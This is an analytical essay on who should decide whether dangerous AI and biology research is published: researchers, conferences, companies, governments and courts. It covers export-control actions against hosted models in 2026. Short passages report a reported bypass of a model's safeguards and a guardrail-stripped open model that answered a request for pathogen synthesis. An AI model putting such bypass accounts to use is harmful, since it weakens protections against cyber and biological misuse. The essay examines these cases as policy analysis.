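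Filtering makes misuse harder, though how much harder varies widely between models. It also hinders honest users, since Evo 2 is less useful to virologists than to other biologists. And it is probably a poor defence against hacking, because a model that can repair software has learned much of what an attacker needs.

### Safety research that also improves models

Some techniques that make models safer, such as data filtering, can also make them more capable. O'Brien and colleagues used filtering to remove dangerous knowledge, but Epoch AI gives training-data filtering as an example of an innovation that could reduce the computing power a developer needs. Much the same process can remove low-quality web pages or text about pathogens. If better data is behind most recent progress, as Epoch AI thinks it might be, publishing better filtering methods could spread every capability faster.

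Bostrom thought that laboratories should share safety techniques as long as this didn't reveal too much else. Researchers could try to estimate how much else a technique reveals. Suppose a safety technique also cuts training costs by 10%, when those costs already fall by two-thirds each year. Publishing it would bring a dangerous capability forward by about five weeks. That is worth accepting for a technique that makes models much harder to misuse, but not for a trivial improvement in safety.

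*Deep Ignorance* seems easy to justify on this basis because the filtering left general abilities unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues also released unfiltered models so others could study the difference. They had not trained them to compete with the best models of their size, so the marginal risk was probably low.

When the side effect is large, researchers could share the technique privately with the biggest developers first, since they are likely to reach dangerous capabilities first. But this would increase their advantage, and outsiders couldn't check whether the technique worked. Developers of open models may need the technique even more, because they can't monitor their users.

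### What each line catches and misses

| Line | What it catches | What it misses | What it may stop needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Pathogen recipes and attack code | General training methods | Vaccine research and work on fixing software |
| What is released | Finished models that nobody can monitor or recall | Papers that make every capability cheaper | Weak or outdated models |
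| Measured capability | Models with dangerous abilities that testers look for | Training methods, and abilities that appear with later tools | Models no more dangerous than those already public |
| Marginal risk | Releases that give some group a new ability | A large total increase made of small steps | Little, if the comparison is accurate |

For models, the lines work reasonably well together. Subject matter and the type of release are easy to check, so they can show which publications need a closer look. Developers can then test a model with its safeguards removed, hold it back if it exceeds a fixed limit, and use marginal risk to decide whether to release models below that limit.

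A review of general training methods could concentrate on the few with very large effects. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. But reviewers would have trouble recognising such a method in time. The transformer's advantage was much smaller in easy tests than in harder ones, so early experiments could have made it look far less important than it was. A committee strict enough to catch the next such method would probably delay many harmless papers too. It therefore seems better to publish most general methods and concentrate restrictions on the models trained with them, even though some of those methods will help dangerous groups.

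## Who decides: researchers, conferences and companies

For most AI research, whoever has the result applies these rules, so a dangerous finding stays private only while everyone who has it chooses to keep it private.

### The most optimistic judge

Suppose ten laboratories have made the same harmful discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − 0.1)<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. For twenty laboratories, it is about 88%.

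When several laboratories can each publish a finding, the one most optimistic about publishing it decides for all of them, even if their judgment is good on average. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can happen even when nobody is selfish or careless.

Auction bidders have a similar problem, since the winner is often the person who most overestimated what the item was worth. Sensible bidders therefore bid less than their own estimate. A researcher can make the same correction by supposing that everyone else with the result has decided against publishing, then reassessing the case for publishing. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the only person able to act should do so whenever they estimate the value of acting as above zero. If four people could act, each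 should do so only if their estimate is above 1, which is the size of a typical error in this example. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse doesn't afflict everyone who can act alone, since people who allow for their own fallibility can largely escape it.

Researchers often don't know how many others have the same result. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. After war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed.

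The 65% figure depends on the laboratories making independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same safety test, they will tend to be wrong together. If they always agree, ten laboratories are no more likely to publish by mistake than one, and the chance falls to 10%. If they share a single judgement half the time and judge separately the other half, the chance is 38%. AI laboratories probably fall between these extremes, since they read the same papers and run many of the same tests. But if a shared test misses the danger half the time, the risk is 50% even when every laboratory follows it.

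Shared errors also change how much a laboratory can learn from others' restraint. Suppose a result is as likely to be harmful as harmless, and each laboratory judges such results correctly 90% of the time. One laboratory thinks the result is safe, but two others think it is dangerous. If all three judged independently, there is a 90% chance that the result is harmful. If the two cautious laboratories ran the same test, their judgments count as one, and the chance falls to 50%. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, accepted that real decision-makers are unlikely to have independent information, and that allowing for this makes the model far more complex.

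### The most cautious judge

Requiring everyone to agree before anyone publishes would prevent the unilateralist's curse, but it would also let one mistaken reviewer block a harmless paper. If each of ten reviewers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to such a paper, the chance that at least one blocks it is 65%. The table compares three rules for ten people who make independent mistakes 10% of the time.

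| Rule | Chance that a harmful result gets out | Chance that they hold back a harmless result |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them may publish | 65% | Almost zero |
| Six must agree | About 1 in 7,000 | About 1 in 600 |
| All ten must agree | Almost zero | 65% |

A majority vote does very well here, though much less well if the voters share the same mistaken beliefs.

James Diggans told a National Academies workshop that the most cautious reviewers had outsized influence over Microsoft's study of DNA screening. He wanted more formal norms about which information is too hazardous to publish. Nick Sofroniew of the biology company EvolutionaryScale said at the same workshop that outside experts had agreed fairly easily about one of its protein models. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. Clear criteria can reduce the influence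 of a single nervous reviewer, but criteria limited to concrete, immediate risks could also lead reviewers to ignore a danger that nobody has seen yet.

Someone also has to decide who votes. If only people who could publish the result can vote, that excludes those who never started the work because they thought it was a bad idea, as well as everyone the result might harm. But outsiders can't easily judge a secret result unless they know what it is, and telling enough of them amounts to publishing it.

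A more basic objection to deferring to the group is that the group may be wrong or self-serving. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. One critic's essay is titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. In the 2013 version of their paper, they also concede that deference can help groups that are already powerful to act together. This is a serious worry in AI, where an agreement among a few leading companies not to publish could look a lot like a cartel.

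### Who knows enough, and who benefits

Researchers, conferences and companies all make these decisions, and each has different knowledge and different reasons to get them wrong.

| Decider | What they know | What they gain | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | How the work was done, but often little about attackers | Jobs, grants and credit from publishing | Employers, funders and other researchers |
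| Conferences and journals | The paper, and whatever their reviewers can add | Prestige from important papers | Their research community |
| Companies | The work, their unreleased models and how customers use the released ones | Recruits and reputation from publishing, or an advantage over rivals from secrecy | Owners, customers and regulators |

Researchers, conferences and companies all lack a strong reason to give the right weight to people outside the field who might suffer from a mistake. The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, also points out that researchers know the technology best but rarely have training in risk assessment.

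*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In it, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", described in the question as a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Respondents could therefore agree without wanting to give anyone a veto over publication.

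Among the researchers, 84% thought that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same of the trained model, though most of the others weren't asking for secrecy. On average, they thought authors should be encouraged but not obliged to share models. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers.

Researchers surveyed in September and October 2019 trusted scientific associations more than companies to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and trusted Facebook least of the American companies. This gives some support to independent review, but the survey is old and only 17% of those contacted took part. Respondents answered while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, and they were not thinking about downloadable models that can break into computer networks.

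### What the Partnership on AI recommended

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) spread the responsibility across the field with six recommendations:

1. Researchers should say in their papers what is new, why they did the work, what its consequences might be and how much computing power they used.
2. They should make discussing those consequences a normal part of research.
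3. Research leaders should review possible consequences early, when a team can still change its plans.
4. Leaders should commend people who identify risks.
5. Conferences and journals should assess how well authors have considered the consequences.
6. They should set up a separate process, with experts from several fields, to judge whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands.

Reporting the computing power used helps reviewers estimate who could repeat the work. The recommendations also separate the quality of an author's discussion of risks from the danger of the paper itself. If reviewers rejected papers because of the risks authors disclosed, authors would soon disclose fewer. For a dangerous paper that otherwise deserves publication, the separate panel could suggest removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

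The scheme is voluntary, and it works badly if institutions adopt it separately. For example, a conference that requires all data to be public might reject a paper because the team withheld dangerous training data. The Partnership also worried that a completed review could create a false sense of security.

### What ethics review has stopped

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Zhang and colleagues write that it rejected four papers that year on ethical grounds. But according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), the conference could not yet reject a paper for ethical reasons alone. Both accounts can be true only if the four papers also had other problems.

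*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference accepted eight papers on condition that their authors make changes, and all eight eventually appeared. It rejected one on ethical grounds because its authors couldn't realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

Many of the concerns had little to do with proliferation. They included missing consent, poorly paid data workers and datasets that their creators had withdrawn. Some did involve misuse, such as papers that described attacks on working systems before the authors had properly warned the operators. The organisers wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive", so few rejections don't mean that it failed, but they are little evidence that a conference can stop a dangerous paper.

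Luck also played a large part in which papers were flagged. In an experiment, NeurIPS sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees. The original committees flagged 23 papers and the duplicate committees flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is still more than the overlap of about 0.6 expected from random flagging. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found more papers that reviewers should have flagged, including some on generating faces and voices.

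Flagging has remained fairly rare. NeurIPS (2023) reported 502 flagged papers that year, 3.77% of submissions, down from 4.37% the year before. In its call for 2026 reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that ethics reviewers only advise and the main programme committee decides what to accept. The committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the conference's code of ethics only in rare situations.

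An author whose paper is rejected can submit it elsewhere. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tracked papers that reviewers had flagged at ICLR, another leading conference. They searched for later versions of 1,857 that had been rejected or withdrawn, and found 446.

| Change in the later version | Papers |
|---|---|
| None that addressed the concern | 217 |
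| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Eighty-three percent of the authors left the research itself unchanged. They often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. One researcher told the team that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Only three of the 25 researchers the team invited agreed to an interview, so the explanations are less well supported than the numbers.

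Even the 83% figure needs some care, since the search couldn't find projects that authors had abandoned because of a flag, which would be the clearest successes. Some flags were probably also mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2021, both reviewers saw no ethical problem in about a third of the flagged papers that had two ethics reviews, and leaving such papers unchanged is reasonable.

Resubmission recreates the unilateralist's curse, because a paper needs only one conference to accept it. If each conference independently has a 30% chance of missing a real problem and accepting the paper, an author who tries three conferences has a 66% chance of getting it published. Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially and say whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then reassess the problem without being bound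 by the first conference's verdict. Nishi and colleagues also propose that conferences review some projects before the authors collect data or run experiments.

Neither change would help much once a paper is public. Many researchers post a preprint, a version released before peer review, and they can put code and weights online at the same time. At the National Academies workshop, the computational biologist Anthony Gitter said that many developers of biological AI tools "don't care about publications" and post models on their own sites. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on its blog. A conference can deny such work a prize or a place in its programme, but that matters much more to a student looking for a job than to a company with millions of users.

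### Safety and commercial secrecy

Companies can stop a paper before anyone outside sees it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) says the aim was to keep competitors from benefiting. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to research.

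Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company also held back work showing Google's own models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Hiding a model's poor results protects its reputation but doesn't make anyone safer. Delaying a paper about a rival's weakness could be sensible if the company tells the rival first, as researchers do with software flaws.

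That suggests a rough way to separate the motives. A company that withholds something for safety should be willing to share it with whoever can reduce the danger, and to say what would have to happen before it published. Anthropic's handling of software flaws largely meets this standard, since it reports flaws to maintainers and sets deadlines for publishing the details. A fixed six-month embargo on commercially valuable methods doesn't, because it ends on schedule whether or not the danger has been reduced.

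Companies often have both safety and commercial reasons for withholding the same information. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, training data and training method. Anthropic wrote the same year that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. This is a coherent safety reason, because general methods spread capabilities. But withholding such research also keeps valuable methods from competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters. The Partnership on AI warned in 2021 that companies could use responsible publication as a cover for protecting intellectual property.

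Companies also have mixed reasons for withholding models or details about them. Safety easily explains why OpenAI did not release the versions of gpt-oss that it had trained for dangerous tasks, but the company's vagueness about o1's training protected a commercial lead. Meta cited both security and performance when it kept Muse Wonder closed.

Companies can have commercial reasons to release a model's weights as well as to withhold them, so a release by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai is no better evidence of public spirit than an American company's decision to withhold weights. Outsiders also learn little from releases about who inside a company can block a paper, or how often that happens.

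A company may lose researchers if its publication rules are strict. Tom Hurd, whose firm Zeki Data tracks the AI job market, told Nolan that DeepMind's recruitment worsened while it was tightening its rules. In the second quarter of 2023 it was hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only about two. The publication rules are unlikely to be the main cause. Staff also mentioned low morale, better pay elsewhere and shares in companies about to go public, and the largest group of leavers, 25%, went to Anthropic, which is not known for giving its models away.

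One fairly easy improvement would be to disclose companies' influence on papers. The Partnership on AI suggested that authors report any changes their employers made to a paper, though it hadn't worked out how to enforce this. Such a rule would reveal some edited papers but wouldn't address those that a company never submits.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced many of these problems in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in Malta that September.

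Journals were better prepared for this than AI conferences are. In 2003, after two controversial virus studies, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information and to seek outside advice. Bostrom and colleagues describe the bird flu papers as a case where journals used that procedure.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that people could misuse, recommended that both teams publish their main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board had no power to censor the papers, so the researchers and journals still had to decide. The journals were willing to consider redaction, but wanted a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, for example to watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses. In January 2012 leading flu researchers,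 including Fouchier and Kawaoka, paused this kind of experiment while the debate continued.

In February the World Health Organization convened a group in Geneva that consisted largely of flu experts and included both lead authors. The group favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In late March the NSABB looked at revised versions and reversed its recommendation. It unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and voted 12 to 6 to support publishing the essential content of Fouchier's.

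The board gave several reasons. The revised papers explained the risks and benefits more clearly, and no longer seemed to contain information that would immediately enable someone to cause harm. Fouchier's also made clear that, contrary to what many people had believed, ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. The board had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance, and there was still no practical way to share the details with only the right people. Both papers appeared within three months, Fouchier's after the Dutch government had granted an export licence.

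The vote on Fouchier's paper shows how much the decision rule can matter. The board would have kept its objection if dropping it had required unanimity, or even just more than a two-thirds majority. The Partnership on AI instead points out that nobody knows whether the authors and journals would have followed the board's original advice if the board had stood by it. There was also no way to share restricted details at the time, a problem that biologists have since begun to solve, as IBBIS did for Microsoft's DNA-screening data.

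The US government responded by moving the decision to an earlier stage, before a paper was finished. In the same week as the board's reversal, it issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, if the research involved any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. Agencies could then ask for safer methods or agree in advance how to communicate the results. In 2014 a second policy gave research institutions similar duties.

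Under the Bio Funders Compact, which the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative launched in 2024, private funders agree to consider biosecurity before they pay for a project. A funder has more leverage than a journal, since a team can send a rejected paper elsewhere but can't easily do an expensive experiment without money. The companies that train the most capable AI models pay for much of their research themselves, so no outside funder considers the risks of that research before it starts.

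## Who decides: governments and courts

A government can stop a publication even if its authors, a conference and a company would all allow it. US officials have mostly turned to export controls, which Cremean (2026) defines as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. These rules are much stricter about sharing information privately than about publishing it.

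### How export law treats publication

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods, software and "technology", meaning the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of a company's private information about how to produce Nipah virus or ricin. Sending that information abroad can require a licence.

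Under US law, technology can be exported without leaving the country. If an American in a Manhattan office gives controlled technology to a Canadian colleague, the law treats this as an export to Canada, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

The regulations make two large exceptions. The first is "published" information, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The second is "fundamental research", which is scientific work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that controlling widely available information would be futile and hamper legitimate research and public debate.

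Publishing information can remove it from export control. A company that emails an unpublished method to one foreign colleague may need a licence, but if it posts the same method online for everyone, the regulations usually stop applying. Classified information remains restricted either way, and the separate rules for military technology have a narrower exception for published material. General training methods easily fall outside export control because researchers ordinarily publish them.

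This is an odd result if the aim is to prevent proliferation, because telling one known recipient is usually less dangerous than telling the whole world. It can also hinder safety testing. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreigners, and Bloomfield and colleagues point out that Microsoft's DNA-screening study had co-authors in Switzerland and Britain. The dual-use rules let companies share much of this information with allied nationals without a licence, but the military rules rarely do. A licence can take a month or more, while AI companies try to finish their tests in weeks. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to run such tests.

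The US government can narrow the exception to export controls for published information. For example, machine-ready files for 3D-printing a gun remain controlled even after someone posts them online. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could try to write a similar rule for model weights.

### The rule on weights

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, during its last week in office. The rule put model weights on the export control list for the first time. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, companies would need a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The requirement applied worldwide, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

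*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted published weights. Officials had judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. They also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a more powerful model. A company might therefore need a licence to send a very powerful model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone.

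BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies that they could be guilty of aiding a violation if they helped a company from outside a short list of countries train a controlled model and the weights were then exported without a licence.

In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Many lawyers now describe the rule as rescinded, which is less exact.

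### The order of 12 June 2026

Thirteen months later, the same administration used export law to restrict access to two hosted models. On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreigner could have access to Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Within hours, the company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

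Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately impose a licence requirement on one company, immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department fairly regularly sends such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. But it had never used one so broadly, and the letter did not explain the danger in detail.

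The two sides gave very different accounts of it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way past Fable's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks called the result a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

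Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described something much smaller, a technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. No tester had yet found a method that broadly unlocked the model's hacking abilities, though the company expected someone eventually would. Anthropic argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

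If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order reduced risk very little, because an attacker could switch models. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, which led some observers to suspect a grudge, as the Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since at least February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The security concern may still have been valid, but outsiders couldn't judge it because the letter was secret and stated no standard.

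On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent the Commerce Department twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, and whether open-weight models with similar capabilities remained in unrestricted use. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

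### Whether access is an export

The letter rested on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the regulations let BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision fits the order badly, because the order applied to every foreigner, including a Canadian lawyer with no connection to any intelligence service. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual reason to worry about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for turning that worry into a worldwide requirement.

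A more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Rozenshtein, a law professor who considered the government's authority at least plausible, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

| What the government might control | Why export law might cover it | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself | They stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control reaches only foreign staff |
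| Dangerous answers | An answer could contain information needed for a controlled item, such as a hacking tool | The letter identified no such answers or items |
| Any use of the model | Users might get past the safeguards | A user never receives the model |

The letter took the broadest approach, which has the weakest support in earlier rulings. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and they were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests many members thought BIS didn't already have that power. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that the rules deal with the transfer of a particular item from one party to another, whereas a hosted model is a service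 that people can use continuously from anywhere.

Commerce could reply that access lets rivals distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rules exclude object code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one. The risk of distillation would also be a better reason to stop a few customers from sending millions of requests than to cut off everyone.

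Controlling models' answers has a firmer legal basis, but it could go much further than the government intended. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about military equipment. Each produced information that export rules probably control in at least one category, though nobody tested the information by building the equipment. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the company running the model is the exporter and can be liable even if a user tricks the model. The exception for published information often wouldn't apply, because a private answer to one customer isn't a publication and may combine facts in a way that nobody has published. If applied strictly, this reading would make nearly every leading developer an unlicensed exporter.

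Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic itself might have invoked the exception, since it covers widely disseminated software. The exception does not fit Fable well, because Anthropic sold access to the model without letting anyone copy it. Posting the weights online would have given the company a much stronger claim, and would also have made the model impossible to withdraw.

### How the order ended

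On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5, the safer public version, stayed offline for a few more days, while some defenders could again use the less restricted Mythos 5.

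Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June because it had built its product on Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company accused the Commerce Department of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the company's law firm.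 No court ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so the department could make the same claim again.

Its officials have hinted that it might. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the order rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model", but that another part of Commerce carries out such assessments. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he answered that companies now knew the government had tools to limit the spread of their models.

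Anthropic said in its statement on the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Mayer Brown describes one way to get closer to this under existing rules. BIS could identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a temporary control that applies to every developer. Rival companies would then at least know the standard, though the control would still rest on the doubtful claim that access to a model counts as an export.

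### The voluntary review and the September accord

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that Kessler called the current framework for releases. The order told agencies to set up a voluntary process in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and help choose trusted partners for early access. The process was in use by 26 June, when another developer, at the government's request, gave its new models first to a small group of partners. The developer called this a short-term step.

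The review sounds like a period of early access for defenders, with a government helping to choose them. After June, it is hard to call the review voluntary. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that any company that refuses faces the threat of export controls.

Open-weight models apparently don't go through the review. MacCarthy attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association, which were fighting proposals to restrict Chinese open models. Their campaign included the open letter of July 2026. MacCarthy agrees with them that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks their campaign "overshot its mark", because opposing a ban is no reason to exempt these models from testing. Meta had tested its closed Muse Spark 1.1 and disclosed that the model had altered an outside company's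 systems. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense that a later version could avoid the government's review because Meta planned to release the weights.

Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and base their decision on the results. This addresses the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. The research director of CivAI, a non-profit, told a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed that he wanted to start a pandemic, asked how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies to the objection that people can remove the safety features of closed models too, through distillation or further training. His reply is weaker because a company can watch for both on its own servers.

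The exemption therefore seems to have the priorities reversed, because a review before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw.

On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

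Outside auditors could reduce the need to rely on companies' own accounts of their unreleased models. The accord also includes some developers of open models, since Meta and Nvidia publish weights. But it is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to stop a release, and none of the six companies is Chinese.

### What the Constitution allows

If the US government tried to stop a publication, it would have to justify doing so under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means blocking speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers.

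The government did better, at first, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. But the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as restricted from the moment anyone thinks of it. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article, writing that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

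The order lasted about six months. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, so no higher court decided whether Warren had been right. The magazine then published the article.

The case offers some support for restricting a paper that contains a specific recipe for mass killing. It offers weak support for restricting general AI research, which has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act and no comparably direct link to a weapon. The injunction also didn't bind Hansen, because it didn't name him, and an injunction against publishing AI research would have the same weakness.

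In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the source code along with a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, as if the program were a weapon. He sued, and in 1999 two of the three appeal judges in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* found that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

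The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government could still license some publications, but not with unlimited discretion. They objected that officials had no clear standards, no firm deadline for a final decision and no duty to defend a refusal in court. They limited their ruling to source code and didn't hold that all software is speech. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling no longer counted as precedent. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, before that court could decide the case.

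Later courts agreed that code can be speech but gave the government more room to regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program expressed something but held that the law could target its function.

Weights are harder to classify than any of these. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether they are speech. One argument that they are is that researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and interpretability research depends on this. But nobody can read billions of numbers as a cryptographer reads source code, and most people download a model to use it rather than study it. That makes weights look more like object code, or like the DVD program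 in *Corley*.

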